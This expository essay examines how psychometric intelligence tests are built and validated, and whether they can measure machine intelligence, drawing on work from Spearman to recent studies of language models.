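# Choosing what to test for in machine intelligence

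## How human intelligence tests are built and checked

An intelligence test is a standard set of problems that psychologists use to compare people's mental abilities. Researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) systems want a similar test for machines, and they face the same choices as the makers of human tests: which abilities count, which problems to use for each ability, and how much weight to give each result in the total. Psychologists have argued over those choices since the early 1900s, and most of the terms in the debate about machines come from their field, psychometrics.

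### Items, batteries and norms

The smallest unit of a test is the item, a single question or puzzle with a rule for scoring it. Items of one kind make up a subtest. A test battery is a set of different tests that an examiner gives together and usually combines into one score or a profile of scores.

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), the most widely used IQ test for adults, is a battery in this sense. In its Block Design subtest, the examinee arranges red and white blocks to match a pattern. In Similarities, the examinee explains how two words are alike, and in Coding, the examinee copies symbols that stand for digits within a time limit. In the current fifth edition, seven subtests determine the overall score, called the Full Scale IQ. These take 45 minutes, according to the publisher, Pearson. A longer version with ten subtests gives separate scores for verbal comprehension,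 visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), working memory and processing speed.

A raw score of 31 points on Block Design means little by itself. To interpret it, the publisher first gives the battery to a norm sample, a group that resembles the population in age, education and so on, and then reports where each later examinee would stand in that group. Pearson's *WAIS-5 by the numbers* (2025) puts the norm sample for the fifth edition at 2,020 people. Scorers add up the subtest results and convert the total to a scale on which the average for the examinee's age group is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. If z is the examinee's distance from the average in standard deviations, then

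IQ = 100 + 15z.

Someone one standard deviation above the average therefore has an IQ of 115, and about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115.

An IQ is thus a position within a population, not an absolute quantity like length or weight. The IQ that corresponds to a given raw score changes as the population's scores change. In many countries, raw scores rose by the equivalent of roughly three IQ points a decade over the twentieth century, so publishers have to collect new norms periodically to keep the average at 100.

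### Reliability and validity

Before anyone trusts such a score, psychometricians want to know whether it is consistent. Classical test theory, which goes back to the English psychologist Charles Spearman, splits an observed score X into a true score T and an error E, so that X = T + E. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between the people tested:

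ρ = σ²(T) / σ²(X).

A vocabulary test is reliable if people who take two equivalent versions of it in the same week get nearly the same score both times. Adding more items of the same kind makes the test more reliable. Doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.60 raises its reliability to 0.75, according to the standard formula, which is included in the primer on measurement theory in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026).

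Lengthening a test does less to make its scores dependable when the tasks differ from one another. When examiners set realistic pieces of work instead of short items, a person's result depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, and a dependable score requires many tasks. Peh and colleagues call this the most important empirical result in that kind of testing. It is an early sign that the choice of tasks can matter as much as careful marking.

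A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. Peh and colleagues stress that a test has no validity apart from that interpretation and use. An English vocabulary test might work well for placing native speakers in a reading class but badly for judging how well recent immigrants reason.

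Psychologists gather several kinds of evidence for validity. The simplest is a correlation with an outcome the tester cares about, such as later job performance. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures rise and fall together, here across people. An employer with no interest in whether applicants can arrange blocks may still use a block test because it predicts job performance.

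Content validity is how well a test's items cover what the test is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, write that a tester establishes it by defining a universe of items and sampling systematically from it. A spelling test, for example, has content validity if its words are a fair sample of the list the class had to learn. This procedure works only where people accept the universe as a definition of the thing they want to measure, and there is no agreed universe of items for intelligence.

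When no such universe exists and no single outcome can serve as the standard, the tester needs construct validity. A construct is the attribute that a test is meant to measure, such as reasoning or memory, and construct validity is the extent to which the evidence as a whole supports that interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example in which scores on a test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. X might measure proneness to anxiety, but it could equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. The investigator then finds that X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with classmates' ratings of tenseness, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. Ambition now looks like a poor explanation, though no single correlation is decisive and a new result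 could change the conclusion.

The same process can lead psychologists to trust a test more than the judgments they first used to validate it. They originally valued the Binet scale, the French forerunner of modern IQ tests, because its results agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils. Cronbach and Meehl observed in 1955 that a psychologist would now trust a score of 135 even if three teachers called the pupil stupid. They compare this to the thermometer, which replaced the human sense of heat as the standard for temperature. The comparison is only partly fair, because physicists also had a theory of heat that explained why mercury expands, while psychologists still know little about what causes the correlations between mental tests.

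Tests commonly go wrong in two ways. A test may leave out part of its construct, as a memory test would if it used only strings of digits. Or its scores may depend on something outside the construct, as arithmetic scores would depend on reading ability if the questions were in difficult English.

The second fault can affect one group of people more than another, and this is the concern behind measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same construct in the same way in two populations. For a single item, it requires that people with the same level of ability θ have the same chance of success whichever group they come from:

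P(correct | θ, group) = P(correct | θ).

An arithmetic item about how many footballers remain on the pitch after two red cards mostly tests subtraction in Britain. In the United States, it also tests whether the examinee knows the rules of soccer, so a lower American score would be weak evidence of worse arithmetic. Testers look for such items by matching people from the two groups on their total scores and comparing their success on one item at a time. This method assumes that most of the battery already works alike in both groups. If every item had the same fault, the matching would not reveal it. Finding that a test works alike for British men and women also does not show that it works alike in Britain and the United States, which has to be checked separately.

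### One ability or several

This leaves open how many abilities there are to measure. In *General Intelligence* (1904), Spearman reported how strongly results in different school subjects correlated at an English preparatory school for boys. He also included the ability to tell apart two notes of nearly the same pitch and talent for music, which seemed to have little to do with schoolwork. The table shows his correlations. The bottom row comes from a later factor analysis of the same figures.

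| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | – | | | | | |
| French | 0.83 | – | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |
| Loading on g | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Every correlation in Spearman's data is positive. Boys who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others, and even those with a good ear for pitch tended to be better at Latin and Greek. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold and have found it in many test batteries since. Spearman's sample was small (the pitch figures came from 22 boys), so most of the evidence for the pattern comes from the later replications.

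Factor analysis summarises such a table by replacing many correlated measures with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called factors. The simplest version has one factor, and each test has a loading, which is its correlation with that factor. Under this model, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. The analyst searches for the loadings whose products come closest to the observed correlations. Here, six loadings reproduce fifteen correlations quite well. For Classics and French, the product is 0.96 × 0.88, or 0.84, against an observed 0.83. For French and pitch, it is 0.59 against 0.65, which is close to the worst fit in the table.

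The general factor, or g, is the single factor that accounts for most of what the tests in a battery share. Squaring a test's loading on g gives the proportion of the differences in people's scores on that test that g accounts for. This proportion averages 63% across Spearman's six measures, but 40 to 50% is more typical in modern batteries. Because g summarises differences between people, it can describe where someone stands relative to others, but not how much of that person's mind consists of g.

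Spearman thought a single mental capacity lay behind all these results, and that any test of a school subject or a sense was another estimate of it. If so, the choice of tests would hardly matter, provided there were enough of them. But he allowed that closely related subjects share something extra. In his data, what two Latin exercises had in common overlapped only 74% with what two French exercises had in common. Later researchers with more data found too many such links between related tests for one factor to explain.

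Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman, raised a more basic objection. He argued that if the mind consists of many small, independent processes, and each test draws on a large sample of them, then any two tests will share some processes and their scores will correlate positively, even without a general capacity. The positive manifold is a solid finding, but Spearman's explanation of it remains one of several candidates. For this reason McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, separates psychometric g, the statistical factor, from theoretical g, whatever brain mechanism might produce it, which nobody has yet identified.

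The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone disagreed with Spearman. In the 1930s he extended factor analysis to several factors at once, and in 1938 he proposed seven primary mental abilities: verbal comprehension, word fluency, number, spatial visualisation, associative memory, perceptual speed and reasoning. On this account, two people with the same total score may be good at quite different things, so the total hides what a tester most wants to know. A reanalysis showed that g could also explain Thurstone's data, so the statistics did not settle the disagreement. Thurstone later accepted that the seven abilities correlate with one another, which leaves room for a general factor above them.

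Most test designers now use a compromise, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human abilities on three levels. General intelligence (g) is at the top. The middle level contains broad abilities, including fluid reasoning, comprehension-knowledge (what a person has learned from education and culture), working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as induction, which belongs under fluid reasoning, and knowledge of word meanings, which belongs under comprehension-knowledge. The number of abilities varies by author and date. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics*, a 2025 paper, gives about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. The 2026 meta-analysis *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* gives 17 broad abilities and describes the theory as a way of classifying tests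 that does not explain how skills develop.

The three men behind the name never agreed on whether g belongs at the top level. John Carroll believed in g, though he conceded it might be a mathematical artefact. John Horn rejected it, and Raymond Cattell preferred several general capacities. According to McGrew, who worked with both Carroll and Horn, a test author brokered the joint label in 1999 for practical reasons, while two publishing projects were under way. McGrew's own analysis supports Carroll's view. It covers 46 tests from an American battery, the Woodcock–Johnson III, and 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. All 46 loaded on a general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.86, and the analysis also found ten narrower factors.

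Critics have called this kind of evidence circular, because the designers of the Woodcock–Johnson tests used the theory to build the battery and then used the battery's norm data to confirm the theory. McGrew considers the complaint out of date and cites a study of six batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. The study is good evidence that people's scores group together much as the theory predicts, but it cannot show that the list of abilities is complete, because factor analysis can only find abilities that somebody has already written tests for.

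All of these checks used human test-takers. The norms describe a sample of people, the variance in the reliability formula is variance between people, and g comes from correlations across people. Studies of invariance compared one group of humans with another. Cronbach and Meehl even define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". Some of these checks are therefore hard to apply to machines. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality to 17 language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They checked reliability and validity where they could, but left out factor analysis because it needs a proper sample of individuals, and it is unclear how anyone would draw one from language models.

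## Why widening the set of tests leaves no clear boundary

The first people to try intelligence-test problems on computers wanted hard problems and had little interest in norms or samples. In the early 1960s Thomas Evans, of the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories in Massachusetts, wrote ANALOGY, a program for questions of the form "A is to B as C is to which of these figures?" In *A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems* (1964), Evans gave several reasons for choosing such problems, including their use in college admission tests as a "touchstone of intelligence".

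Evans wrote out each drawing by hand as a list of lines and arcs with coordinates, and ANALOGY worked from these lists rather than from pictures. The program split each drawing into separate objects and calculated which objects were inside, above or to the left of others. It then looked for a rule that turned figure A into figure B, and loosened the rule just enough that it also turned figure C into exactly one of the answers. In Evans's worked example, figure A has a dot above a triangle that contains a small rectangle. Figure B has no dot, and the rectangle is to the left of the triangle. The rule is to delete the dot and move the inner shape out to the left of the outer one.

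A decade later Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, asked for something much broader. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (1973), he complained to a symposium of psychologists that nobody was combining their separate experiments into one account of the mind. One of his remedies was a single program that would take in the instructions for many different tasks and carry them out. He thought a standard intelligence test would make a suitable set of tasks, "say the Wais or the Stanford-Binet" (the latter is the American descendant of Binet's scale).

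Newell wanted the test because its variety would force separate theories into one working system. He did not claim that the Wechsler subtests covered the whole of intelligence. When he discussed another remedy, the close study of one complex task such as chess, he conceded that "no task is universal" and put off the question of completeness. That was reasonable for his purpose, but anyone who wants to use the battery to decide whether a machine is intelligent needs to address that question.

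### From intelligence tests to all mental tests

In 2003 Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski, of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, turned the idea into a definition of AI. They argued that psychologists already measure intelligence, so AI should consist of building machines that do well on psychologists' tests, and they called this programme Psychometric AI. In *Psychometric artificial intelligence* (2011), Bringsjord traces the programme back to Newell and restates its two definitions.

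Under the narrow definition, being intelligent means excelling at every intelligence test that psychologists have established and validated. Bringsjord and Schimanski thought this too narrow and soon replaced it. Their wider definition describes a field that builds systems to perform at least solidly on every such test of intelligence or any other mental ability, including "tests of artistic and literary creativity, mechanical ability, and so on". This change added more kinds of tests and lowered the required performance from excellent to solid.

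Bringsjord and Schimanski had good reason to widen the class of tests. A program like ANALOGY can master one kind of item and do nothing else. Bringsjord quotes a 1987 textbook that rejects IQ tests for machines because programmers would have to prepare the machine specially for every task. He answers that this complaint applies only to narrow tests. The Wechsler scale has a Comprehension subtest in which the examiner might ask, in ordinary conversation, why tyres are rubber and not plastic. Bringsjord and Schimanski also wanted to include the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which include an exercise in listing unusual uses for tin cans. Their robot, PERI, had got as far as Block Design, which it solved in under a second of computing time before assembling the blocks with a gripper.

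General-purpose language models now take instructions in plain English and can answer both the tyre question and the tin-can question, so they come close to the single program that Newell had in mind. The remaining difficulty is the phrase "and so on". Bringsjord and Schimanski expected this problem and replied to a critic who said that requiring success on "any possibly existing" psychometric test made the programme ill-defined. They said they would accept tests that were new to their robot, as long as someone had validated each one by the ordinary statistical standards of psychometrics.

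This reply could mean that a machine must pass every mental test psychologists have validated by the day of its examination, or that it must pass every test anyone will ever validate. Besold (2014), in *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI*, thinks the definition almost certainly means the first, because that set of tests is finite and the second reading would be useless as a standard.

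A finite set of tests is open to an objection that Besold raises against the narrow definition. Engineers could build a separate module for each test, plus a program that recognises which test it has received and calls the right module. Being intelligent would then amount to choosing the right module. Adding creativity tests would only increase the number of modules. Also, if a publisher releases a new validated test in January, a machine that was intelligent in December may no longer be, even though the machine hasn't changed.

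The open-ended version avoids both problems, and it fits better with what Bringsjord and Schimanski said about unseen tests. But no examiner could give all those tests, so any result would come from a sample. Under Cronbach and Meehl's condition for content validity, a sample can represent a universe only if people first agree on that universe, and this one includes tests that nobody has invented yet.

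### What validation can and cannot settle

The reply also relies on the word "validated" to limit the class, but ordinary psychometric standards are not suited to this because they apply only after somebody has named the construct. Psychologists could use the same correlations and reliability coefficients to validate a test of map reading, pitch discrimination or telling wines apart. These statistics would not establish whether wine tasting belongs in a test of intelligence. That depends on the meaning of "mental ability", which has no statistical definition.

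Spearman's principle widens the set of tests even further. He held that any test that correlates with g is good for measuring intelligence, whatever its content. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) point out in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that this principle needs a population of test-takers. It would let in endless new tests for people, and it is unclear how to apply it to machines at all.

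So it matters that psychologists have almost always validated their tests on people, in order to compare them with one another. In a choice reaction time test, for example, the examinee presses one of several buttons as soon as the matching light comes on. Faster people tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so the task has ordinary psychometric evidence behind it. Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015), in *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, ask whether anyone should expect the same correlation in machines. There is no obvious reason to, because a program's reaction time depends heavily on the hardware, and the same program would react faster on a newer computer without reasoning any better.

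Less peculiar tests might still be valid for machines, but this would need evidence, because inferring ability from a score usually depends on facts about how people learn. A forty-word vocabulary test can estimate a vocabulary of many thousands of words because people pick up words from reading and conversation, and someone who knows "obdurate" will nearly always know "stubborn" too. But a programmer can give a machine only the forty words on the test, and the same score would then measure only its knowledge of those words.

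Dowe and Hernández-Orallo make a similar point about difficulty. Testers call an item hard when few people solve it, but someone can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. Human g loadings don't predict what will be difficult for machines either. Computers are good at arithmetic, which has a fairly low loading in people, and quite simple programs are good at completing a series of numbers or letters, which has a high loading. Reading distorted letters, the usual task in the CAPTCHAs that websites use to keep out automated visitors, presumably has a very low loading, yet it was difficult for the machines of the time.

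Besold and colleagues organise such objections around two conditions. A test is necessary for intelligence if every intelligent system would pass it, and sufficient if every system that passes it is intelligent. They examine six features of human tests and judge which condition each one puts in doubt.

| Feature of human intelligence tests | An intelligent machine might fail | An unintelligent machine might pass |
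|---|---|---|
| Their makers took human beings as the model | Yes | Yes |
| Examiners give them in a particular way | Yes | – |
| Their makers adapt them to particular kinds of people | Yes | Yes |
| Scores usually refer to norms for a population | Yes | Yes |
| Practice improves people's scores only to a limited extent | – | Yes |
| They combine many abilities and factors | Yes | Yes |

The human model underlies most of the other entries. Over a century, test makers adjusted their batteries until they worked for people. For example, they removed items that were unfair to some cultures and added kinds of task until one unusual talent was no longer enough for a high score. They had no reason to make the same adjustments for machines.

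The argument about administration has lost some of its force since 2015. Besold and colleagues worried that only a system built for a human test's format could take it, but current language models read instructions and images without special preparation. The argument about practice has become more serious. People who train for Raven's Matrices, a test of visual patterns with a high g loading, make limited gains. But developers train language models on enormous collections of text, which may include published test items and their answers.

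IQ norms are hard to apply at the extremes. Besold and colleagues ask what it would mean for a machine to have an IQ of 20 or of 524. A score of 524 is about 28 standard deviations above the human average. Only about one person in 2,000 scores above 149, so a norm sample of the size Pearson used for the current Wechsler scale would contain roughly one such person. Above that level there is almost nobody to compare the machine with, so its score comes from extending the formula.

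The argument about many abilities weakens the narrow definition most, because it applies to people as well. Besold and colleagues mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who would have scored poorly on some validated tests. His paralysis alone would have prevented him from arranging blocks. If intelligence requires excellence on all validated tests, Hawking lacked it, and so do most people. Requiring only solid performance would count most people as intelligent, but still not Hawking. The obvious fix is to require success on most tests, or a high enough weighted total, but then someone has to choose the weights, and Besold and colleagues say they do not know how to do this for machines.

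They conclude that there are "serious doubts" about both conditions, which seems about right. The six arguments show how the inference from score to intelligence could fail, but not that it fails for every test and every machine.

*Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the OECD, gives six more reasons not to use human tests directly on AI, some of which overlap with those above. The most basic is that human tests lack measurement invariance outside the human population, and often outside the adult population, so the same score can reflect different abilities. Developers can also build a system for one particular test. AI systems may use far more data and computation than a person, and may depend on hidden human work such as labelling examples. Their abilities also overlap only partly with ours, which is the subject of the next section.

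His other two reasons apply less well today. He wrote that many AI systems are components instead of agents, and that when people say AI can do both A and B, they usually mean that one system does A and a different one does B. Now a single model can attempt nearly every written test in a battery, and developers routinely run models as agents. These changes make the comparison with a human examinee fairer, but they don't establish invariance.

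### A small program and a special battery

In the same year that Bringsjord and Schimanski launched their programme, Pritika Sanghi, a student at Monash University in Australia, and her colleague David Dowe reported that a computer program with only about 960 lines of code could get an average IQ score. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, it was a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

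In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) list nine common kinds of question. The program handled three of them: missing numbers, missing letters, and missing beginnings or endings of words. For number series, it tried a few stock patterns, such as adding a constant (7, 10, 13, 16), multiplying by a constant (3, 6, 12, 24) or adding the last two numbers. For word questions, it searched a list of 25,143 words. It scored between 59 and 112.5 on twelve tests, averaging 96.27.

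Sanghi and Dowe helped the program by retyping most of the questions in a format it could read. They also gave it 1/n of a point, the average result of guessing, for any question with n possible answers that it could not handle. The choice of tests helped too, because eight of the twelve came from one author, H. J. Eysenck, and the program averaged about 106 on those, compared with about 78 on the other four. None of the twelve was the Wechsler scale or the Stanford-Binet, so a supporter of Psychometric AI could fairly object that Sanghi and Dowe never gave the program the established, validated tests that the definition requires.

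Even so, their result is strong evidence that a score on a few kinds of question should not be interpreted in a program as it would be in a person. Because of the positive manifold, a person who is good at number series will usually be reasonably good at following an argument or planning a journey, but this program could do neither. Sanghi and Dowe suggest that IQ tests are easy to automate because giving one takes so little intelligence. The examiner reads out questions with known answers and, unlike the judge in a conversation, ignores earlier replies.

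More varied tests would certainly have defeated the program in 2003, as supporters can point out, but it is doubtful that variety alone is a lasting solution. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, a 2017 survey by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, covers about thirty programs, starting with ANALOGY. Half had appeared since 2011, and very few could take more than one kind of test. The survey warns that if a test collection contains only a few kinds of problem, developers can use a "big switch", a small program that passes each problem to a specialised solver. It recommends using many different kinds of problem and software that keeps generating new ones. This makes it harder to prepare a program for the tests, but someone still has to decide which kinds of problem the software should generate.

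The psychologist Douglas Detterman proposed to leave that decision to experts. After IBM's computer Watson beat two human champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in early 2011, Detterman (2011), in *A challenge to Watson*, offered to work with the editorial board of the journal *Intelligence* and members of the International Society for Intelligence Research to put together a unique battery of tests and give any computer that took it an actual IQ score. At the easier level of the challenge, programmers could supply data and algorithms to suit the tests. At the harder level, they had to supply all the algorithms without knowing what the tests would be. Detterman said that only a computer that passed the harder level could count as truly intelligent.

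Keeping the tests secret is a sensible defence against a big switch, but it leaves open how the board would choose them. Besold and colleagues ask what would qualify a test for the battery, what guidelines the board would follow if it wrote new tests for machines, and whether those tests would still be useful for people. They also ask what would happen if a machine passed. The board might well be tempted to replace the battery with one that people could still pass and the machine could not.

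Dowe and Hernández-Orallo think this would turn the battery into an elaborate CAPTCHA. Website owners choose CAPTCHA puzzles that people can solve and current programs cannot, and replace them once programs can solve them too. If the board chose tests the same way, the results would show how far machines still differed from people that year. They would not necessarily reveal much about intelligence, because the board would have chosen the tests for being hard for computers, regardless of how well they measure intelligence in humans.

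This is a fair criticism of one way the board might behave. Detterman could avoid it by publishing a rule for choosing tests before seeing any results, and then keeping to it. The rule might be to take a few tests for each broad ability in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. That would stop the board from changing its standard after seeing results, but the rule would come from a theory of human abilities. The board's expertise and all the data it could draw on also concern human intelligence.

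### Whether human tests stay valid for language models

Most of these arguments date from before language models could take a whole battery of tests, and researchers can now check some of them directly. The best evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, though it is only indirect because their questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality measure attitudes rather than abilities. Their design goes further than most because they also checked whether a model's score matched its behavior.

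Jung and colleagues paired each questionnaire with a realistic task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for male and female candidates, and the researchers counted words that reflect gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas. The researchers ran each model five times. They also collected answers from 150 Americans to see how consistently people respond when the wording of a question changes.

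Most models were about as consistent as people when the researchers rephrased the questions. Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect, although it should make almost no difference. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 28% of the time on the racism one. Such low figures suggest that an option's position influenced the answer more than its meaning did.

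In people, questionnaire scores for sexism and racism rise together, and they did across the models too, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Two other relationships known from human studies also appeared, with correlations of 0.43 and −0.37. With only 17 models, several from the same families, chance could produce correlations close to this size. Still, all three were in the expected direction, which a psychometrician would normally take as support for the tests.

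Across the models, however, questionnaire scores had only weak positive or even negative correlations with what the models did in the realistic tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote letters for women full of words like "warm" and "generous". Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements about women trigger the caution that developers train into their models, while a request for a reference letter does not. The gap might be smaller for ability tests, where the examinee has to solve a problem instead of describing an opinion. The researchers also used only one task per questionnaire, and a different task might have given different correlations. Still, the study gives clear reason not to rely on patterns among test scores alone, because those patterns resembled the human ones even though the scores did not predict behaviour.

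Reddy (2025) makes much stronger claims on much weaker evidence in *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, a study closer to intelligence testing. He tested language models on four of the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory: fluid reasoning, learned knowledge, quantitative reasoning, and reading and writing. He marked every answer twice, first by whether it matched the expected text exactly and then by whether a language model judged that it contained the right idea. Across 1,800 answers, the two sets of marks had a correlation of only 0.175. Reddy concludes that human tests and language models are fundamentally incompatible, and presents some of his conclusions as theorems.

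They are not theorems. "Theorem 1" says that the general factor in language models is a function of correlations in the training data, constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to prompts, and side effects of how the model splits up text:

g(LLM) = f(D, A, P, T).

Reddy does not define f, state any assumptions or give a proof. One can write almost any quantity as an unspecified function of four things that might affect it. He adds that this general factor has nothing in common with the human one, but that claim does not follow from the formula and is at most a hypothesis to test.

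The "Impossibility Theorem of Cross-Substrate Measurement" appears under the heading of a remark, and consists of one calculation. Every model in the results scored 100% on 50 knowledge questions under exact matching. If eight models each had a one-in-two chance on every question, the probability of that would be

(1/2⁵⁰)⁸ = 1/2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹²⁰.

The arithmetic is correct and rules out that all eight models were guessing at random, but it has no bearing on whether human tests can measure machines. Eight accountants would probably all get full marks on 50 simple sums, and nobody would conclude that arithmetic tests are impossible. The further proposition that no mind can fully evaluate another that works on different principles also comes without a proof.

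The data also have problems. The abstract reports exact-match scores near zero on the knowledge questions, while the results section reports 100% for every model. The judge awarded only 25% to 62% on the same questions. Under Reddy's marking rules, the judge's scores should not be lower than the exact-match scores, because an answer that exactly matches the expected text must also contain the right idea. A fault in the scoring software would explain this more simply than the alien nature of machine minds. The IQ figures are also unreliable. Claude 3 Opus did at least as well as GPT-4 on all four abilities under both marking methods, yet Reddy gives it an IQ of 85 and GPT-4 an IQ of 99. He also mentions nine models but reports results for eight, because he lists one twice.

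One modest finding probably still holds: human tests given to language models need a marking scheme that accepts a right answer in a long sentence. On quantitative questions, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 98% with the judge and 30% with exact matching, presumably because it put correct numbers inside explanations. The exact matching was a flaw in how Reddy gave the test, the kind Besold and colleagues meant when they wrote about administration, and he could have fixed it without a new theory of machine intelligence.

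There is little good evidence yet on whether human ability tests stay valid for language models. Jung and colleagues show that validity can fail to carry over even when the scores look right, but they studied only three attitude questionnaires, which is too narrow a basis for conclusions about ability tests such as block puzzles and vocabulary. Still, anyone who wants to interpret a machine's score as they would a person's needs evidence that the test is valid for machines, and its record with people is not enough.

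### Keeping or dropping the human standard

If examiners accept only tests that psychologists have validated on people, they have a definite list at any given date, with manuals, norms and a human average to aim for. Besold considers this an advantage over the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by talking to both, because researchers can quantify their progress. A human standard also seems appropriate if the goal is human-level AI, and Besold expects that any such system would eventually have to do well on these tests. But he denies that doing well would be enough. Some people with savant syndrome have one extraordinary skill alongside severe difficulties elsewhere, and a machine might likewise get top marks on every available test but lack something that none of them covers.

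A list that psychologists validated on people also has predictable gaps. Test makers leave out tasks that every healthy adult can do, because such tasks reveal no differences between adults to correlate or rank. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo observe that ordinary IQ tests therefore omit some important parts of intelligence, which are tested only in young children, people with intellectual disabilities or animals. For example, no IQ test for adults checks whether the examinee understands that a cup still exists after someone puts it in a cupboard. Testers can safely assume that a person understands this, but it may be among the first things worth checking in an unfamiliar machine.

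The examiners could fill these gaps by dropping the human requirement and admitting any test that is valid for machines, but then they would have to define "valid" without reference to people. They could correlate test scores across many language models with success at some kind of work, but someone has to choose the work, and a different choice could validate different tests. Or they could follow Dowe and Hernández-Orallo and derive tests from a mathematical definition of the ability in question, but then that definition would set the scope instead of the ordinary standards of psychometrics. Bringsjord and Schimanski wanted those standards to decide how the list continues after "mechanical ability, and so on". Examiners who apply them with people as the reference group will admit tests that may mean nothing for a machine and exclude abilities it may lack. If they drop that reference group,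 they can't validate any test until someone has decided what it is supposed to measure and in whom.

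## What makes an ability count as intelligence worth measuring

People often run together three questions about a skill: whether it is an ability, whether it is part of intelligence, and whether it is worth measuring. The answers can differ. Running 100 metres is an ability, and athletics coaches have good reason to time it, but hardly anyone considers it part of intelligence. Knowing that a hidden cup still exists probably is part of intelligence, but there is little point in testing healthy adults for it. Willingness to take risks isn't an ability at all, because it concerns what a system tends to do and not what it can do. At Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, leave such tendencies out of their list of ten mental faculties, but they still want someone to measure them, because they affect how safely a system behaves. (AGI is artificial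 general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks.)

In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that allows an individual to perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. Controlling a robot's arm counts because it involves processing information, but the arm's strength does not count. An ability can be necessary for a task but not sufficient. Driving, for example, requires some spatial ability but also other abilities. The definition covers telling wines apart as well as reasoning, so it does not determine which abilities belong to intelligence.

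In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) approaches this question using a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones that scientists could use. Carnap judged a new definition by how close it stays to the everyday concept, how exact it is, how many general laws it helps scientists state, and how simple it is. Defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres might do well on everything except closeness to the everyday concept, and Chen rejects it only for that reason. But a scientific definition may depart somewhat from ordinary usage, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish because the narrower concept was more useful to them. Carnap thought it made little sense to call such a definition right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. Ordinary usage can therefore exclude sprinting, but it helps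 little in deciding whether new or disputed abilities count as intelligence.

### Four criteria and five hard cases

Five abilities are useful for testing possible criteria. The first is fast arithmetic, which machines have done better than people since the nineteenth century. The next two, reaction time and musical skill, correlate with intelligence test scores in people. The last two are abilities that machines have and people lack. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words that software has converted into numbers, whereas people have to see writing or feel it in braille. LiDAR measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses, and some self-driving cars use it to build a three-dimensional picture of the road.

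| | Do more intelligent people have more of it? | Does it help with many different goals? | Does it help in acquiring other abilities? | Do we care about its results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast arithmetic | Yes | Yes | In people | Yes |
| Reaction time | Yes | Only where moments count | Hardly | Yes |
| Musical skill | Yes | Only parts of it | Hardly | Yes |
| Reading tokens | No, people lack it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
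| LiDAR perception | No, people lack it | Mostly for getting around | A little | Yes |

The criterion closest to ordinary psychometric practice is to test for abilities that intelligent people have, meaning abilities that tend to be stronger in people who do better on other mental tests. Without that correlation, digesting food would also count. Reaction time and musical skill meet this criterion. But it assumes that we already have a test that identifies intelligent people, so it mostly extends the list we started with. It also transfers badly to machines, as Besold and colleagues argued about reaction time.

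If we count only abilities that humans have, we exclude processing tokens or LiDAR data just because people can't do it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that humans cannot detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. If we met a species that could, our inability would be a poor reason to deny that these abilities took any intelligence.

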